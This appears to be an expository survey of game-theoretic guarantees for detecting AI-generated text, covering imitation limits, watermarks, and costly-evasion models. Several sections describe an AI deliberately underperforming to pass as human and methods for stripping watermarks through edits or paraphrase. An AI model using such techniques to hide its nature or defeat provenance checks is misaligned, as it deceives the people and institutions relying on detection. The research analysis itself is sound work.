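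A small alteration also does not guarantee quality. Changing one digit turns the correct answer "6302" into the wrong answer "6303", while a completely rewritten essay may be excellent. Barni and Tondi use the maximum-change limit to keep an altered image looking like the original. The limit protects quality only if the original was good and the attacker wants to keep it.

For the same reason, Barni and Tondi do not define the payoff by the worst possible pair of sources when neither source is known. The worst pair would always be two identical sources, "for which no meaningful decision is possible".

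A distortion limit is a reasonable assumption for an attacker who has to preserve a particular photograph or recording. It is harder to justify for a student who needs any good essay on a topic, because the student loses nothing by abandoning the first draft. Someone who must keep the content of a particular text is in between, and the result depends on how the model measures change. A paraphrase that replaces most of the words may exceed a limit on changed words, yet count as almost no change if the model measures changes in meaning.

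## Guarantees from capability limits and secret marks

The imitation argument holds only if the generator can write exactly as people do and the detector sees only the text. If either condition fails, the detector may do better than chance. A generator can fail to imitate people because it lacks an ability they have or because its estimate of their abilities is wrong. The company that provides a language model can also give the detector information beyond the text by tying the model's output to a secret key.

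### An AI that misjudges human limits

A generator has a capability gap if genuine sources produce some outputs that it cannot. The machine in the three-reply game could not write C, and this gap let the judge guarantee 70% accuracy. In other tasks, such as arithmetic, machines do better than people. Gans (2025), in *Capability Inversion*, points out that an AI cannot perform above its own ability but can deliberately perform below it. Superior ability therefore doesn't have to reveal that it is an AI.

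Gans treats the problem as one of information design, a branch of game theory about what evidence to give a decision-maker. A designer builds a test to distinguish people from AI systems, and an AI tries to pass as a person. The AI can lower its performance to any level on any task, but it has to rely on its own estimate of how well people do. The main result is that an AI that significantly overestimates human ability in even one domain can't reliably pass an optimally designed test. Gans calls this a capability inversion domain, because the AI fails there by performing "suspiciously well".

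As a small example (the numbers are not from Gans), suppose the detector sees only whether each answer is right. The AI aims for its estimate of the human success rate, and falls short if that estimate is higher than it can achieve.

| | People's success rate | AI's ability | AI's estimate of people | AI's success rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI lacks the ability | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
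| The AI overestimates people | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| The AI's estimate is right | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The second row might describe multiplying two large numbers mentally within a few seconds. A detector that sets five such problems and flags anyone who solves at least two has a detection rate of 91% and a false positive rate of 2.3%. If the AI had estimated people's success rate at 8% instead of 60%, the detector would need roughly 700 problems to get both error rates down to 5%. A test of reasonable length therefore works only if the AI greatly overestimates people's success rate.

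The designer must also know which kind of task the AI misjudges. Suppose there are 20 kinds of task at which people succeed 5% of the time, and the AI overestimates people in only one of them. A designer who does not know which kind it is could set five problems of each kind and flag anyone who solves at least three of any one kind. The false positive rate is again 2.3%, but the detection rate falls to 69%, and the test now has 100 problems. Variation between people can also raise the false positive rate. If 5% of people can solve every multiplication problem and the rest can solve none, even the five-problem test flags that entire 5%.

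Gans's result does not guarantee detection against every strategy within the AI's ability. An AI that can solve every problem can also choose to solve only 5% of them, and Messina's fully informed machine would do so. The AI fails to match people only because its estimate is wrong, so the guarantee ends when the AI corrects the estimate. Messina's quality conditions would also prevent the judge from using a difference in success rates as evidence. If Q records only whether an answer is right (1) or wrong (0) and δ is less than 1, the two replies in a valid round are both right or both wrong, so the judge never sees the machine's higher success rate.

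### Whether the misjudgement would last

Gans argues that AI systems may keep misjudging people even as they improve, because it is difficult to learn about failure from successful examples and because an AI has no bodily experience like a person's. Published writing illustrates the first reason, since it contains many finished proofs and few abandoned attempts. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) makes the related argument that an imitator must know which questions a person could answer in the time available and which answers people are likely to give. In the multiplication task, an AI with the right success rate would still stand out if its wrong answers were random numbers instead of the results of forgetting to carry a digit.

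But an AI's developer can collect human failures directly. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a project that gathered 36,499 responses from 636 people and 37 AI models and used them in 72,191 Turing-like tests. The tests measured whether a system could pass as human, and it could pass with wrong answers if they resembled people's. Such data could correct an AI's estimates. For the multiplication task, 1,000 human attempts would give the success rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and a detector could make little use of the remaining error.

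Evidence on existing systems is mixed. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) cites a claim by Restrepo Echavarría that ChatGPT, running GPT-4, fails the Turing test because it is "too smart". But UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that models have passed as human in conversations of up to 15 minutes, and that the researcher Cameron Jones considers it "relatively easy" to prompt them to do so. Marcus objects in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that such results meet only a low bar, and that fooling many people for a while does not mean fooling a trained judge for hours. The interrogators also chose their own questions, so these conversations were not the optimal tests that Gans's result requires.

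In *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) ran an experiment with more expert judges. They collected game-theory problems from professors and from GPT-5, presented them in a standard way, and asked 67 students who had taken game theory to say which were which. The students were right 50.9% of the time on average, about as often as if they had guessed, but their combined answers distinguished the two sets of problems. The generator had evidently not matched the professors exactly, though one student's answers were too unreliable to show this.

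The designer's one lasting advantage is the freedom to choose new tasks after the AI's training has ended. For each new task, the designer must test a fresh sample of people to learn how well they do, and the AI's developer can do the same once the task is known. A misjudgement about any one task therefore seems unlikely to last if the test matters enough for someone to study it. The designer would have to keep finding new misjudgements, and Gans's result does not guarantee that there will always be another.

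### What a secret key adds

Suppose a prompt has two equally good replies, A and B, which people write equally often. A provider shares a secret key with the detector, and the key generates a fair coin toss for each prompt. The provider's model writes A on heads and B on tails. Its replies look just like people's to anyone without the key, but the detector can check whether each reply matches the toss. The model always matches, while a person matches half the time. Over ten such prompts, a detector that flags only writers who match all ten tosses catches the model every time and wrongly flags a person 1 time in 1,024.

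Such a mark is called a watermark. It escapes the imitation argument because the detector no longer compares texts alone. Let K(z) be the probability that the key generates the random sequence z. The two hypotheses about a text x and the sequence z are then

genuine: probability P(x)K(z)

marked: probability J(x, z)

A person writes without regard to the key, so the joint probability of a text and a key is the product of their separate probabilities. The marked model's text depends on the key, so its joint probability J(x, z) differs from that product. The difference can be large even if J(x, z), summed over all z, equals P(x) for every text x. The detector therefore tests whether the text and the key are independent.

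The green-list scheme, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to one token at a time. The key and the previous token determine a random division of the vocabulary into green and red tokens. The model then gives green tokens extra weight, and the detector reconstructs the divisions and counts the green tokens in the text. Suppose green tokens would have half of the probability at each step, and the mark doubles their weight. About two-thirds of the model's tokens are then green, compared with half of a person's. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a detector that flags 550 or more green ones has a false positive rate below 0.1% and misses almost no marked text. (This treats the colours as independent, which is less accurate if the text repeats phrases.)

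In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) explain that a random key lets the designer limit false positives without assuming anything about how people write. Under Huber's approach, a detector that always flags some particular output cannot guarantee a false positive rate below the contamination fraction. With a key, no output is suspicious in itself, because the outputs the detector flags depend on the key.

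However, the limit is an average over possible keys. If a school uses one key all year and the detector happens to flag a student's essay with that key, it will flag the same essay every time. The limit also assumes that the writer's text is independent of the key, which is false if the writer quotes a long passage from the marked model.

### Choosing the mark and the detector together

Earlier researchers usually fixed either the mark or the detector and looked for the best version of the other. He, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking*, choose both at once. In game terms, the provider and the detector form one player, and their opponent is a genuine source that may have any distribution. Write G₀ for the model's distribution of texts before marking and G for its distribution afterwards. The provider and detector minimise the miss rate under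 two limits:

- The false positive rate is at most α, whatever the genuine source writes.
- The distortion D(G, G₀) is at most ε, where D is some measure of the difference between distributions, such as TV.

He and colleagues assume that G₀ is also the distribution of human text, which is the very case in which a detector without a key can only guess. They find that the lowest possible miss rate is

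min over G with D(G, G₀) ≤ ε of [ sum over x of max(G(x) − α, 0) ].

No scheme can do better. A person might always write the same text x, so the keys for which the detector flags x must have a total probability of at most α. The detector catches the model with x only if the model writes x and the key is one of these, which happens with probability at most min(G(x), α). If G(x) is above α, the model therefore writes x undetected with probability at least G(x) − α.

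Suppose α = 0.01 and a model gives one reply 30% of the time and each of 700 others 0.1% of the time. If the provider allows no distortion, the miss rate is at least 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. The other replies add nothing to this bound because each has a probability below 0.01.

An optimal scheme reaches this limit by using the random sequence to select one text or none. The detector flags only the selected text. In the example, the sequence selects the favourite reply 1% of the time and each of the other replies 0.1% of the time, and the model writes whichever reply is selected. The remaining 29% of the time, the sequence selects nothing and the model writes its favourite reply unmarked. The model still writes each reply as often as before, and any given text written by a person triggers the detector at most 1% of the time.

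Distortion can reduce the miss rate. With a TV limit of 0.1, the provider can cut the favourite reply's probability from 30% to 20% and spread the difference over the other replies, lowering the miss rate from 0.29 to 0.19. He and colleagues show that each unit of TV used this way removes one unit of misses until no misses remain or the other texts have all reached a probability of α. But TV measures only how much the distribution changes, not whether probability moves to a good reply or a bad one.

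If a prompt has only one acceptable answer, such as "6302", and the provider allows no distortion, the detector detects the model's output at most 1% of the time, the same as its false positive rate. Long texts are usually much easier to mark. Even if the most likely token had a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely 200-token text would have a probability below one in a billion. The limit would then allow perfect detection at any practical value of α.

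In the scheme above, the provider designs the random sequence, with a distribution that depends on the model's probabilities. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed continuous distribution, chosen without regard to the model, gives the same lowest miss rate. But the detector then needs the model's probabilities, whereas with a designed sequence it can be a fixed rule that works without them. If the fixed distribution is discrete, the detector may also have to randomise, and in some cases no scheme reaches that miss rate.

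These results describe what is possible for whole texts and are not algorithms for a model that writes one token at a time. The 2024 paper includes a token-level method, which uses a second language model in place of the original during detection. This method adds up weak evidence from each token choice, so the whole-text formula doesn't give its miss rate.

### Guarantees against a limited number of edits

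The discussion so far assumes that nobody has altered the marked text. A user who wants to pass it off as their own may edit it first, and a guarantee against this user requires a limit on the editing. The limit is often on edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

In the green-list scheme, replacing one token can change the colour of two, since the next token's green list depends on the token before it. A text that starts with at least 550 + 2k green tokens still has at least 550 after any k replacements. For k = 40, the text must start with at least 630, and more than 99% of the model's 1,000-token texts do. The detection rate is therefore guaranteed to stay above 99% against any 40 replacements, even if the user knows the key.

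Barni and Tondi's security margin limits such guarantees. To lower the green share from two-thirds to one-half, the user has to turn one-sixth of the tokens from green to red. In a 1,000-token text, about 83 replacements would be enough if each turned two green tokens red. A user without the key cannot choose replacements that precisely. If they replace 250 scattered tokens without knowing the colours, about half of the 500 affected tokens will still be green, and the detector catches more than 98% of the edited texts. Keeping the key secret therefore makes the mark considerably more robust, but the 98% figure is not a worst-case guarantee because it holds only for edits made without information about the colours.

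In 2023, Zhao and colleagues proposed Unigram, a variant of the green-list scheme with a proven guarantee for edits up to a certain distance. In 2024, He and colleagues explored how to design marks that survive paraphrasing.

### The impossibility theorem

Zhang and colleagues distinguish these weak watermarks, which resist only specified kinds of change, from strong ones, which nobody with limited computing power could remove without a significant loss of quality. Their theorem concerns strong watermarks. It requires only that the user's altered reply score at least as high as the original on a quality function, which rates each reply to a prompt from 0 to 1. The wording and content can be completely different. A student, for example, only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

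The theorem assumes that the user can do two things:

- *Judge quality.* The user can find out how any candidate reply scores.
- *Vary outputs.* The user can produce variations of a reply, and each has at least some minimum chance of being as good as the reply it came from. Repeated variation can also lead from any sufficiently good reply to any other, and the result eventually has almost no connection to the starting point.

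The user doesn't need to know the key or even which scheme the provider uses. For every scheme with a false positive rate of at most α, such a user can obtain an unmarked reply of at least equal quality with a probability of about (1 − α)/2, or 45% when α = 0.1. The factor of one-half appears because this version requires the second assumption only for replies above a certain median quality. If the assumption also holds for lower-quality replies, the probability approaches 1 − α. The detector then flags altered replies hardly more often than genuine ones, as in the imitation argument.

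Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking a reply is usually no harder than writing it, and they expect the assumption to become easier to satisfy as models improve. They acknowledge that the second fails for some prompts, such as a set of equations with one solution in a prescribed format. But no watermark is possible in that case either, as the formula of He and colleagues confirms. A harder case for the theorem is a task with many good replies that are difficult to reach from one another, such as writing a computer program, where small changes often break working code. The number of variations the user needs depends on how quickly they lose their connection to the original. The theorem does not give that number for any actual prompt, and it could be impractically large for some tasks.

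### Two feasible sets

A guarantee against 40 replacements and the impossibility theorem can both be true because they place different limits on the user. The guarantee covers only texts within 40 replacements of the original, while the theorem allows any text of equal quality, and most of these are much further away. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a scheme may be able to resist a user who must stay within some distance of the original, but they don't analyze that case.

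The set of replies the user may send matters a great deal in the counting argument behind the miss-rate formula. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely and equally good replies, made up of 20 meanings with 50 wordings each, and the false positive limit is 1%. The detector then flags any particular text under at most 1% of keys. If the user may send any reply with the same meaning as the original, they can always use the same wording for a given meaning, so the 1% limit applies to each meaning as a whole. If they may send any reply of equal quality, the limit applies to all 1,000 replies together.

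| What the user may send | Highest detection rate the provider can guarantee |
| --- | --- |
| Only the original reply | 100% |
| Any reply with the same meaning | at most 20% |
| Any reply of equal quality | at most 1% |

The last row has the same kind of feasible set as Messina's threshold τ, where the security margin was zero. The counting argument shows only that a suitable strategy exists. Zhang and colleagues add that, under their assumptions, a user with modest computing power can carry out such a strategy without the key.

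Which row applies depends on what the user needs to keep. A newspaper checking whether a quotation came from a particular model is looking for nearly the original words, so an edit-bounded guarantee suits it. Zhang and colleagues also consider weak watermarks useful for keeping generated text out of training data and for making cheating less convenient, but expect that such marks "will not foil a determined attacker".

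A determined user may be able to evade detection without editing anything. In the 2026 version of the framework, the hypothesis that a text carries no mark covers both human writing and the output of unmarked models, so the detector is supposed to let both pass. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a student who can get an equally good essay from a model without a watermark, however robust other models' watermarks are.

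## The argument that the game is not zero-sum

The guarantees so far are designed for an opponent who wants only to escape detection, but few real evaders are like this. A student who uses a language model wants a good mark, would rather not spend the evening rewriting, and fears a penalty. A spammer who deletes every sales phrase gets past the filter but sells nothing. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) make this point about image recognition in *Adversaries With Incentives*. Tiny changes to a photograph can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, but that doesn't explain why anyone would want to make them. They think that most opponents pursue their own interests, and that training a classifier against a pure adversary makes it needlessly conservative.

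Detectors have other aims too, such as avoiding false accusations. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio call zero-sum models too pessimistic and build both sides' costs into the payoffs.

A related field, strategic classification, studies people who spend effort or money to change what a classifier sees and get a better result, such as applicants for loans, jobs and university places. In these models, the effort or expense limits evasion as a fixed rule would. Suppose changing a word takes an evader one unit of effort and the penalty for getting caught is equivalent to 40 units. The evader will never change more than 40 words. But if the penalty doubles, up to 80 changes may be worthwhile. A harsher penalty can therefore enlarge the set of evasions that a detector must withstand, unless it deters the person from using the generator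 at all.

### A testing game with costly attacks

Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, add such costs to hypothesis testing. A genuine source emits n independent symbols with distribution p. An attacker instead picks a distribution q from a permitted set, pays a cost c(q), and sends n independent symbols drawn from q. The detector applies a rule φ. Write M(q, φ) for its miss rate and F(φ) for its false positive rate. The payoffs are

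attacker: M(q, φ) − c(q)

detector: −M(q, φ) − wF(φ)

where the weight w reflects how rare attacks are and how much a false positive matters.

These payoffs do not sum to zero, but each player's best responses are the same as in a zero-sum game. The attacker cannot affect wF(φ) and the detector cannot affect c(q), so adding wF(φ) to the attacker's payoff and c(q) to the detector's changes neither player's choices. The attacker then receives M + wF(φ) − c(q), and the detector receives the negative of that. Dritsoula and colleagues call games related in this way best-response equivalent and use the same method in their own model. Yasodharan and Loiseau write that they cannot rely on the convenient properties of zero-sum games, yet they compute the equilibria in their numerical experiments from a zero-sum equivalent.

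The equivalence also shows how an attack's cost, c(q), affects the detector's guarantee. If V is the value of the zero-sum version, the detector's equilibrium strategy keeps its weighted errors, M + wF, at or below V + c(q) for every permitted q. The guarantee is therefore looser for attacks with higher costs. A hard constraint is the extreme case in which c(q) is zero for some attacks and infinite for all others.

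Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that an equilibrium exists if the players may randomise. The detector can then use a likelihood ratio test that compares p with the attacker's mixture of distributions. To find how errors behave as n grows, they make three main assumptions:

- The genuine distribution p is not in the permitted set, which rules out a perfect imitator.
- One attack, q*, is cheaper than all the others.
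- Every permitted attack is closer to q* than to p, as measured by KL divergence.

The errors then fall exponentially, at the same rate as in an ordinary test between p and q*. With enough symbols, the detector catches every permitted attack almost every time. The attacker gains almost nothing by putting more effort into a subtler attack and therefore chooses one close to the attack that requires the least effort.

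Suppose that half of the genuine symbols are ones, and that an attacker may send anything from 70% to 90% ones but has the lowest cost at 80%. If the attacker sends 80% ones, every 100 extra symbols cut the errors by a factor of about 200. A zero-sum attacker, who ignores costs, would send 70% ones, and the factor would be only about 8.

This advantage depends on knowing the attacker's costs. With 300 symbols, a detector designed for the 80% attack flags any sequence with more than about 66% ones, and both of its error rates are below one in a million if the attacker does send 80% ones. If the attacker sends 70% ones instead, the detector misses about 7% of the attacks. A detector designed for the worst case would put the boundary near 60% and keep both error rates below 0.1% against every permitted attack.

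The third assumption matters as well. In one of Yasodharan and Loiseau's experiments, the attacker may send between 60% and 90% ones and loses 0.03 for each percentage point below 90%. Moving to 60% therefore loses 0.9, which is less than the payoff of 1 from certain escape. A test designed for the 90% attack would put its boundary at about 73% and let nearly all 60% sequences through, so the detector has to guard against the subtler attacks too. The errors then fall at a rate of about 0.032 per symbol instead of the 0.111 that the theorem would give.

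### A detection probability for each attack

Attacks can also differ in value. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) let the attacker gain u(v) if the detector misses an attack v and lose d(v) if the detector catches it. The detector loses u(v) or gains d(v) correspondingly, and it also takes a loss from false alarms. As before, the attacker can't influence the loss from false alarms. They therefore call the game "essentially zero-sum" and show that the detector's equilibrium strategy is a minimax strategy. However, this strategy minimizes the worst-case total of the harm from attacks and the loss from false alarms, and the detection rate matters only through its effect on that total.

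The best strategy puts a cap, g, on the attacker's expected gain. If the detector flags v with probability π(v), the attacker expects (1 − π(v))u(v) − π(v)d(v). The smallest probability that keeps this at or below g is

π(v) = max(0, (u(v) − g)/(u(v) + d(v))).

A lower probability would break the cap, and a higher one would only add false alarms. If the detector doesn't know which of several types of attacker it faces, it sets a cap for each type and uses the highest of the resulting probabilities. To apply the strategy, it draws a random number t between 0 and 1 and flags every item for which π(v) is at least t.

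In an example with numbers that are not from the paper, 90% of a bank's genuine payments are for €100, 10% are for €500, and 1% of all payments are fraudulent. A fraudster gets the money only if the payment goes through, and blocking a genuine payment costs the bank 5% of the payment. The bank does best to cap a fraudster's expected gain at €100. It never blocks €100 payments and blocks €500 payments with probability 0.8, so a fraudster expects €100 either way. A stricter cap would cost more in blocked purchases than it would save in fraud. The bank's guaranteed detection rate is zero, because fraudsters can stick to €100, but it is guaranteed to lose at most €100 on average per attempted fraud.

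Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the method with 284,807 card transactions from September 2013. They use only the transaction amounts and replace the recorded frauds with a fraudster who adapts to the detector. The detector flags payments of €700 about 90% of the time when blocking a genuine payment costs 0.6% of its amount, and about 10% of the time when it costs 7.4%. They also show that a detector can learn good caps from labelled examples without first estimating how genuine payments are distributed. This still requires knowing what each attack is worth to each type of attacker, which is easier to estimate for a payment than for an essay.

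### The choice of how much work to give a model

In both models, the attacker has already decided to attack. Someone writing an essay also decides how much of it to have a language model write, and a detector may change that decision. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) studies what happens when schools or conferences use detectors to reduce LLM use or improve quality.

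Each text in their model has several attributes. The detector looks only at the first, z₁, such as the number of stock phrases, and flags the text if z₁ exceeds a threshold ν. Quality Q depends on all the attributes. A user working alone would write a text h, and the model working alone would write ℓ, which has more of the detected attribute. If the user gives a share α of the work to the model, the draft is the blend

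m = αℓ + (1 − α)h.

The user can then edit the draft into a final text z by lowering some of its attributes. The user chooses α and z to maximise

Q(z) − β·1[z₁ > ν] − γ(1 − α) − C(m, z).

The first term is the quality of the final text. The second is the penalty β, which applies only if the detector flags the text. The third is the cost of the work the user does personally, and the fourth is the cost of editing.

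This formula does not require a minimum quality, as Messina's τ does, so the user will submit a worse text whenever the reduction in penalties and effort outweighs the loss of quality.

### When a detector increases model use

As another example with illustrative numbers, suppose an author can either write a text personally or have a model write all of it. Each stock phrase lowers quality by 1, and a detector with a heavy penalty flags any text that contains one.

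| | Author writes | Model writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the argument | 10 | 13 |
| Stock phrases | 2 | 6 |
| Cost of writing | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Utility without a detector** | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Cost of removing all stock phrases | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| **Utility with the detector** | 6.2 | 6.5 |

Without a detector, the author writes the text personally because the stock phrases in the model's version outweigh its better argument. With the detector, the author has to remove stock phrases from either version, so the better argument makes the model the better choice. This effect depends on a false positive, since the detector would also have flagged the author's own writing.

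Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that some user will behave like this once the penalty is high enough. The proof assumes that editing is possible and that, as a draft contains more of the detected attribute, its value after editing falls more slowly than its quality before editing. Raising the penalty further does not help, because the user is already editing the text to avoid it.

If each stock phrase lowers quality by the same amount, this condition is both necessary and sufficient. It then requires the net cost of cleaning a draft (the cost of editing minus the quality gained) to be lower for some draft with more stock phrases than for one with fewer. In the example, the net cost is 1.0 for the author's text and 0.5 for the model's. The condition is demanding because one would usually expect a draft with more stock phrases to have a higher net cost.

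The model also identifies cases in which no user responds to a detector by using the model more. Any one of these is enough:

- Users cannot edit out the detected attribute.
- The detected attribute improves quality or leaves it unchanged, as polish might.
- Lowering the attribute in the final text by one more step costs at least as much when the draft started with more of it.

Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that current detectors do not meet the first condition, because users can get past them by editing.

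### When a detector lowers quality

A detector can lower the quality of texts even if it reduces model use and penalises something bad. Suppose the author alone would write a text of quality 5, while the model would write one of quality 9, which would be 10 without its stock phrases. Nobody can remove these phrases, and the effort of writing the whole text personally lowers the author's utility by 2. Without a detector, the author has the model write the whole text.

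Suppose a detector now flags any text with more than half of the model's stock phrases, with a penalty of 5. Using the model fully gives the author a utility of 9 − 5 = 4. Sharing the work equally gives a text of quality 7 at a cost of 1, for a utility of 7 − 1 = 6. The author therefore shares the work. The number of stock phrases halves, as the detector's designer intended, but quality falls from 9 to 7 because the author also gives up half of the model's advantage in argument.

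If a detector flags polished text, the damage can be more direct, because users may add typos to make their writing seem human. Jagadeesan and colleagues mention tools that automate this.

All these results show only that some possible user responds in a certain way, not how many real users do or what happens on average. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that a detector can also raise quality for some users and leave it unchanged for others. They assume that users know exactly where the detector's threshold lies, that each attribute affects quality separately, and that the same edit takes the same effort in human and generated text. The first assumption favors evaders, who often have to guess what a detector will flag.

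### Evidence from research abstracts

In the model, every user's level of the detected attribute stays the same or rises when a language model becomes available, then stays the same or falls when a detector arrives. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in abstracts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. Readers act as informal detectors there because they have learned to associate words such as "delve" with language models.

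In each of five trials, they sampled 3,000 computer science abstracts for every month from 2013 to 2025 and divided the period from October 2014 to September 2025 into nine overlapping three-year windows. For each window, they selected the 100 words whose frequency in the second year was most surprising given their frequency in the first. A language model then sorted these words into style words and topic words. A word counted as rising and then falling if its peak quarterly frequency was at least 1.5 times that of the first quarter, its final frequency was at most 95% of the peak, and its frequency changed direction at most four times.

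| Average number among the 100 words | Eight earlier windows | 2022–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Style words that rose and then fell | 0 to 0.6 | 26.4 |
| Topic words that rose and then fell | 3.8 to 10.2 | 9.2 |
| All style words | 10.4 to 24.0 | 55.4 |

The style words that rose and fell in the last window included "delves", "intricate" and "underscores". The contrast with earlier years remained when Jagadeesan and colleagues varied the thresholds and used a different model to sort the words.

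This is good evidence that certain style words became common and then less so, but weaker evidence that detection caused the decline. Jagadeesan and colleagues make no causal claim and note that newer language models may use these words less. The data also don't measure how much authors used models or how good the papers were, so they don't test the more surprising results, that a detector can increase model use or lower quality.

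### What survives of the guarantee

A minimax detection guarantee covers every strategy in the feasible set, so it still holds if the generator has other aims. Ehrenberg and colleagues found the same pattern in image classification. They trained one classifier to resist opponents who want any error, and another to resist opponents who gain only if it confuses animals with vehicles. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly.

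| Classifier trained for | No attack | Opponent wants animal–vehicle confusion | Opponent wants any error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any error | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Animal–vehicle confusion | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |

The classifier trained for the worst case did better when its opponents had narrower aims. The other classifier beat it by 6 percentage points against those opponents, but did 12 points worse against an opponent who wanted any error. These are accuracies against particular attack algorithms, not proven guarantees. Designing for the opponent's aims can therefore improve on the minimax choice, but the result can be considerably worse if the designer guesses those aims wrong.

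An opponent's aims can still matter if they lead it to choose a reply outside the feasible set. For example, an author willing to accept a score below τ to avoid a penalty can send a reply that the guarantee does not cover. A hard quality floor suits only an institution that rejects poor work anyway.

A detection guarantee also doesn't cover effects that the payoff leaves out. Inspection games model how an inspector checks that someone is following rules. Avenhaus (2004) explains in *Applications of Inspection Games* that the inspector's first aim is to deter violations. Detection matters if deterrence fails. Suppose a student gains 1 from using a model undetected and loses 4 if caught. The student would expect to lose at any detection rate above 20%, so raising the guaranteed rate from 60% to 80% would deter no more students like this one.

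*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Dritsoula and colleagues describe a solution by Avenhaus and co-authors in which solving an auxiliary zero-sum game gives the best test for a given false positive rate. Minimax theory can thus remain useful inside a game that is not zero-sum. But this approach may lead to a poor choice of test if two tests with the same false positive rate lead people to evade in different ways and the institution cares which.

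### A lower detection rate with a better outcome

Suppose an institute commissions reports from authors who all start with a draft from a language model. The institute can use a detector that looks for polish or one that looks for fabricated references. Each flags 5% of genuine reports. Authors can submit the draft unchanged, insert errors with a free tool, or spend time correcting the references.

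| Author's choice | Quality | Effort | Detected by polish detector | Detected by reference detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submit the draft | 6 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Insert errors | 4 | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| Correct the references | 8 | 3 | 90% | 40% |

The polish detector guarantees a detection rate of 50% and the reference detector guarantees 40%, so a designer who looked only at the guaranteed rate would choose the polish detector.

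An author can submit a draft unchanged, insert errors or correct the references. The author's payoff is quality minus effort, minus 6 times the probability of detection. Without a detector, the payoffs for the three choices are 6, 4 and 5, so the author submits the draft unchanged. With the polish detector, they are 0.6, 1.0 and −0.4, so the author inserts errors. With the reference detector, they are 0.6, −1.4 and 2.6, so the author corrects the references.

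The institute discards flagged reports. A report that it accepts is worth its quality minus 5, because a report that scores below 5 does more harm than good. Its average payoff per generated report is then:

- polish detector: 0.5 × (4 − 5) = −0.5
- no detector: 6 − 5 = 1.0
- reference detector: 0.6 × (8 − 5) = 1.8

The detector with the lower guaranteed detection rate gives the best outcome, and the one with the higher rate is worse than having no detector.

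A minimax analysis would have led to the right choice, the reference detector, if it had used the institute's own payoff. Whichever detector the institute uses, if any, its worst case is an author who inserts errors. Its guaranteed payoff is −0.1 with the reference detector, −0.5 with the polish detector and −1 with no detector. The mistake was using the detection rate as this institute's payoff, not preparing for the worst case. The guarantee of −0.1 is still far below the 1.8 the institute can expect from these authors, but it can count on 1.8 only if it is right about what they value.

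## What raising the quality threshold does to the guarantee

Raising the quality threshold τ leaves the generator with fewer outputs to choose from. If the genuine outputs stay the same, this can't weaken the detector's guarantee, because the generator could already use every strategy that remains. For example, a detector that is right at least 65% of the time against every strategy allowed at one threshold is still right at least that often at a higher threshold.

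But Messina also applies the threshold τ to the human replies. Raising τ therefore changes the distribution the detector has to recognise as genuine, so the guarantee can rise or fall.

### An example with four outputs

Suppose there are only four possible outputs. The detector sees one, which is equally likely to come from a person or the generator.

| Output | How often people produce it | Quality | Can the generator produce it? |
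| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.4 | 0.9 | yes |
| b | 0.3 | 0.8 | no |
| c | 0.2 | 0.6 | yes |
| d | 0.1 | 0.3 | yes |

The generator has access to these figures and can mix a, c and d in any proportions. Without a threshold, its best strategy is to produce each of the three at least as often as people do, for example a 70%, c 20% and d 10% of the time. The total variation distance from the human distribution is then 0.3, which is the probability of b, so no detector can exceed an accuracy of (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. A detector can guarantee 0.65 by labelling b as genuine and everything else as generated. It then catches every generated output and correctly labels the 30% of genuine outputs that are b.

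Now apply a threshold to both sides:

- At τ = 0.5, output d drops out. The remaining human outputs had a total probability of 0.9, so the share of b among them is 0.3/0.9, or one-third. The guaranteed accuracy rises to (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.667.
- At τ = 0.7, output c drops out too. The share of b is now 0.3/0.7 = 0.429, and the guarantee rises to 0.714.
- At τ = 0.85, output b drops out and only a is left. The generator sends a, as people do, and the guarantee falls to 0.5.

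If g is the share of human outputs that pass the threshold τ but that the generator cannot produce, out of all human outputs that pass, then the guaranteed accuracy is (1 + g)/2, as long as the generator can still produce something that passes. Raising τ therefore increases the guaranteed accuracy if it removes a larger share of the human outputs that the generator can produce than of those it can't.

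If the generator can also produce b, then by the imitation argument g is zero and the guarantee is 0.5 at every threshold. Applying a threshold to both sides can enlarge an existing capability gap but cannot create one.

Even the best threshold in this example does little for a school that must avoid false accusations. The detector that guarantees 0.714 flags every *a*, so its false positive rate is 57%. Under a 5% ceiling, a detector can flag *a* only 8.75% of the time, which is also its guaranteed detection rate. Without a threshold, the guaranteed rate would be 7.1%.

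The calculation also assumes that people whose work fails drop out, but they may revise it instead. If everyone who would have written c or d at τ = 0.7 writes a instead, the share of b goes back to 0.3 and the guarantee to 0.65, so raising the threshold has not improved the guarantee. If they all write b, the guarantee rises to 0.80.

### Enforced and assumed thresholds

A filter can enforce the threshold by scoring every output and rejecting those below τ before they reach the detector. Both distributions then change, as in the case just described. The filter works regardless of the evader's objective, but it also rejects some human work, 30% of it at τ = 0.7.

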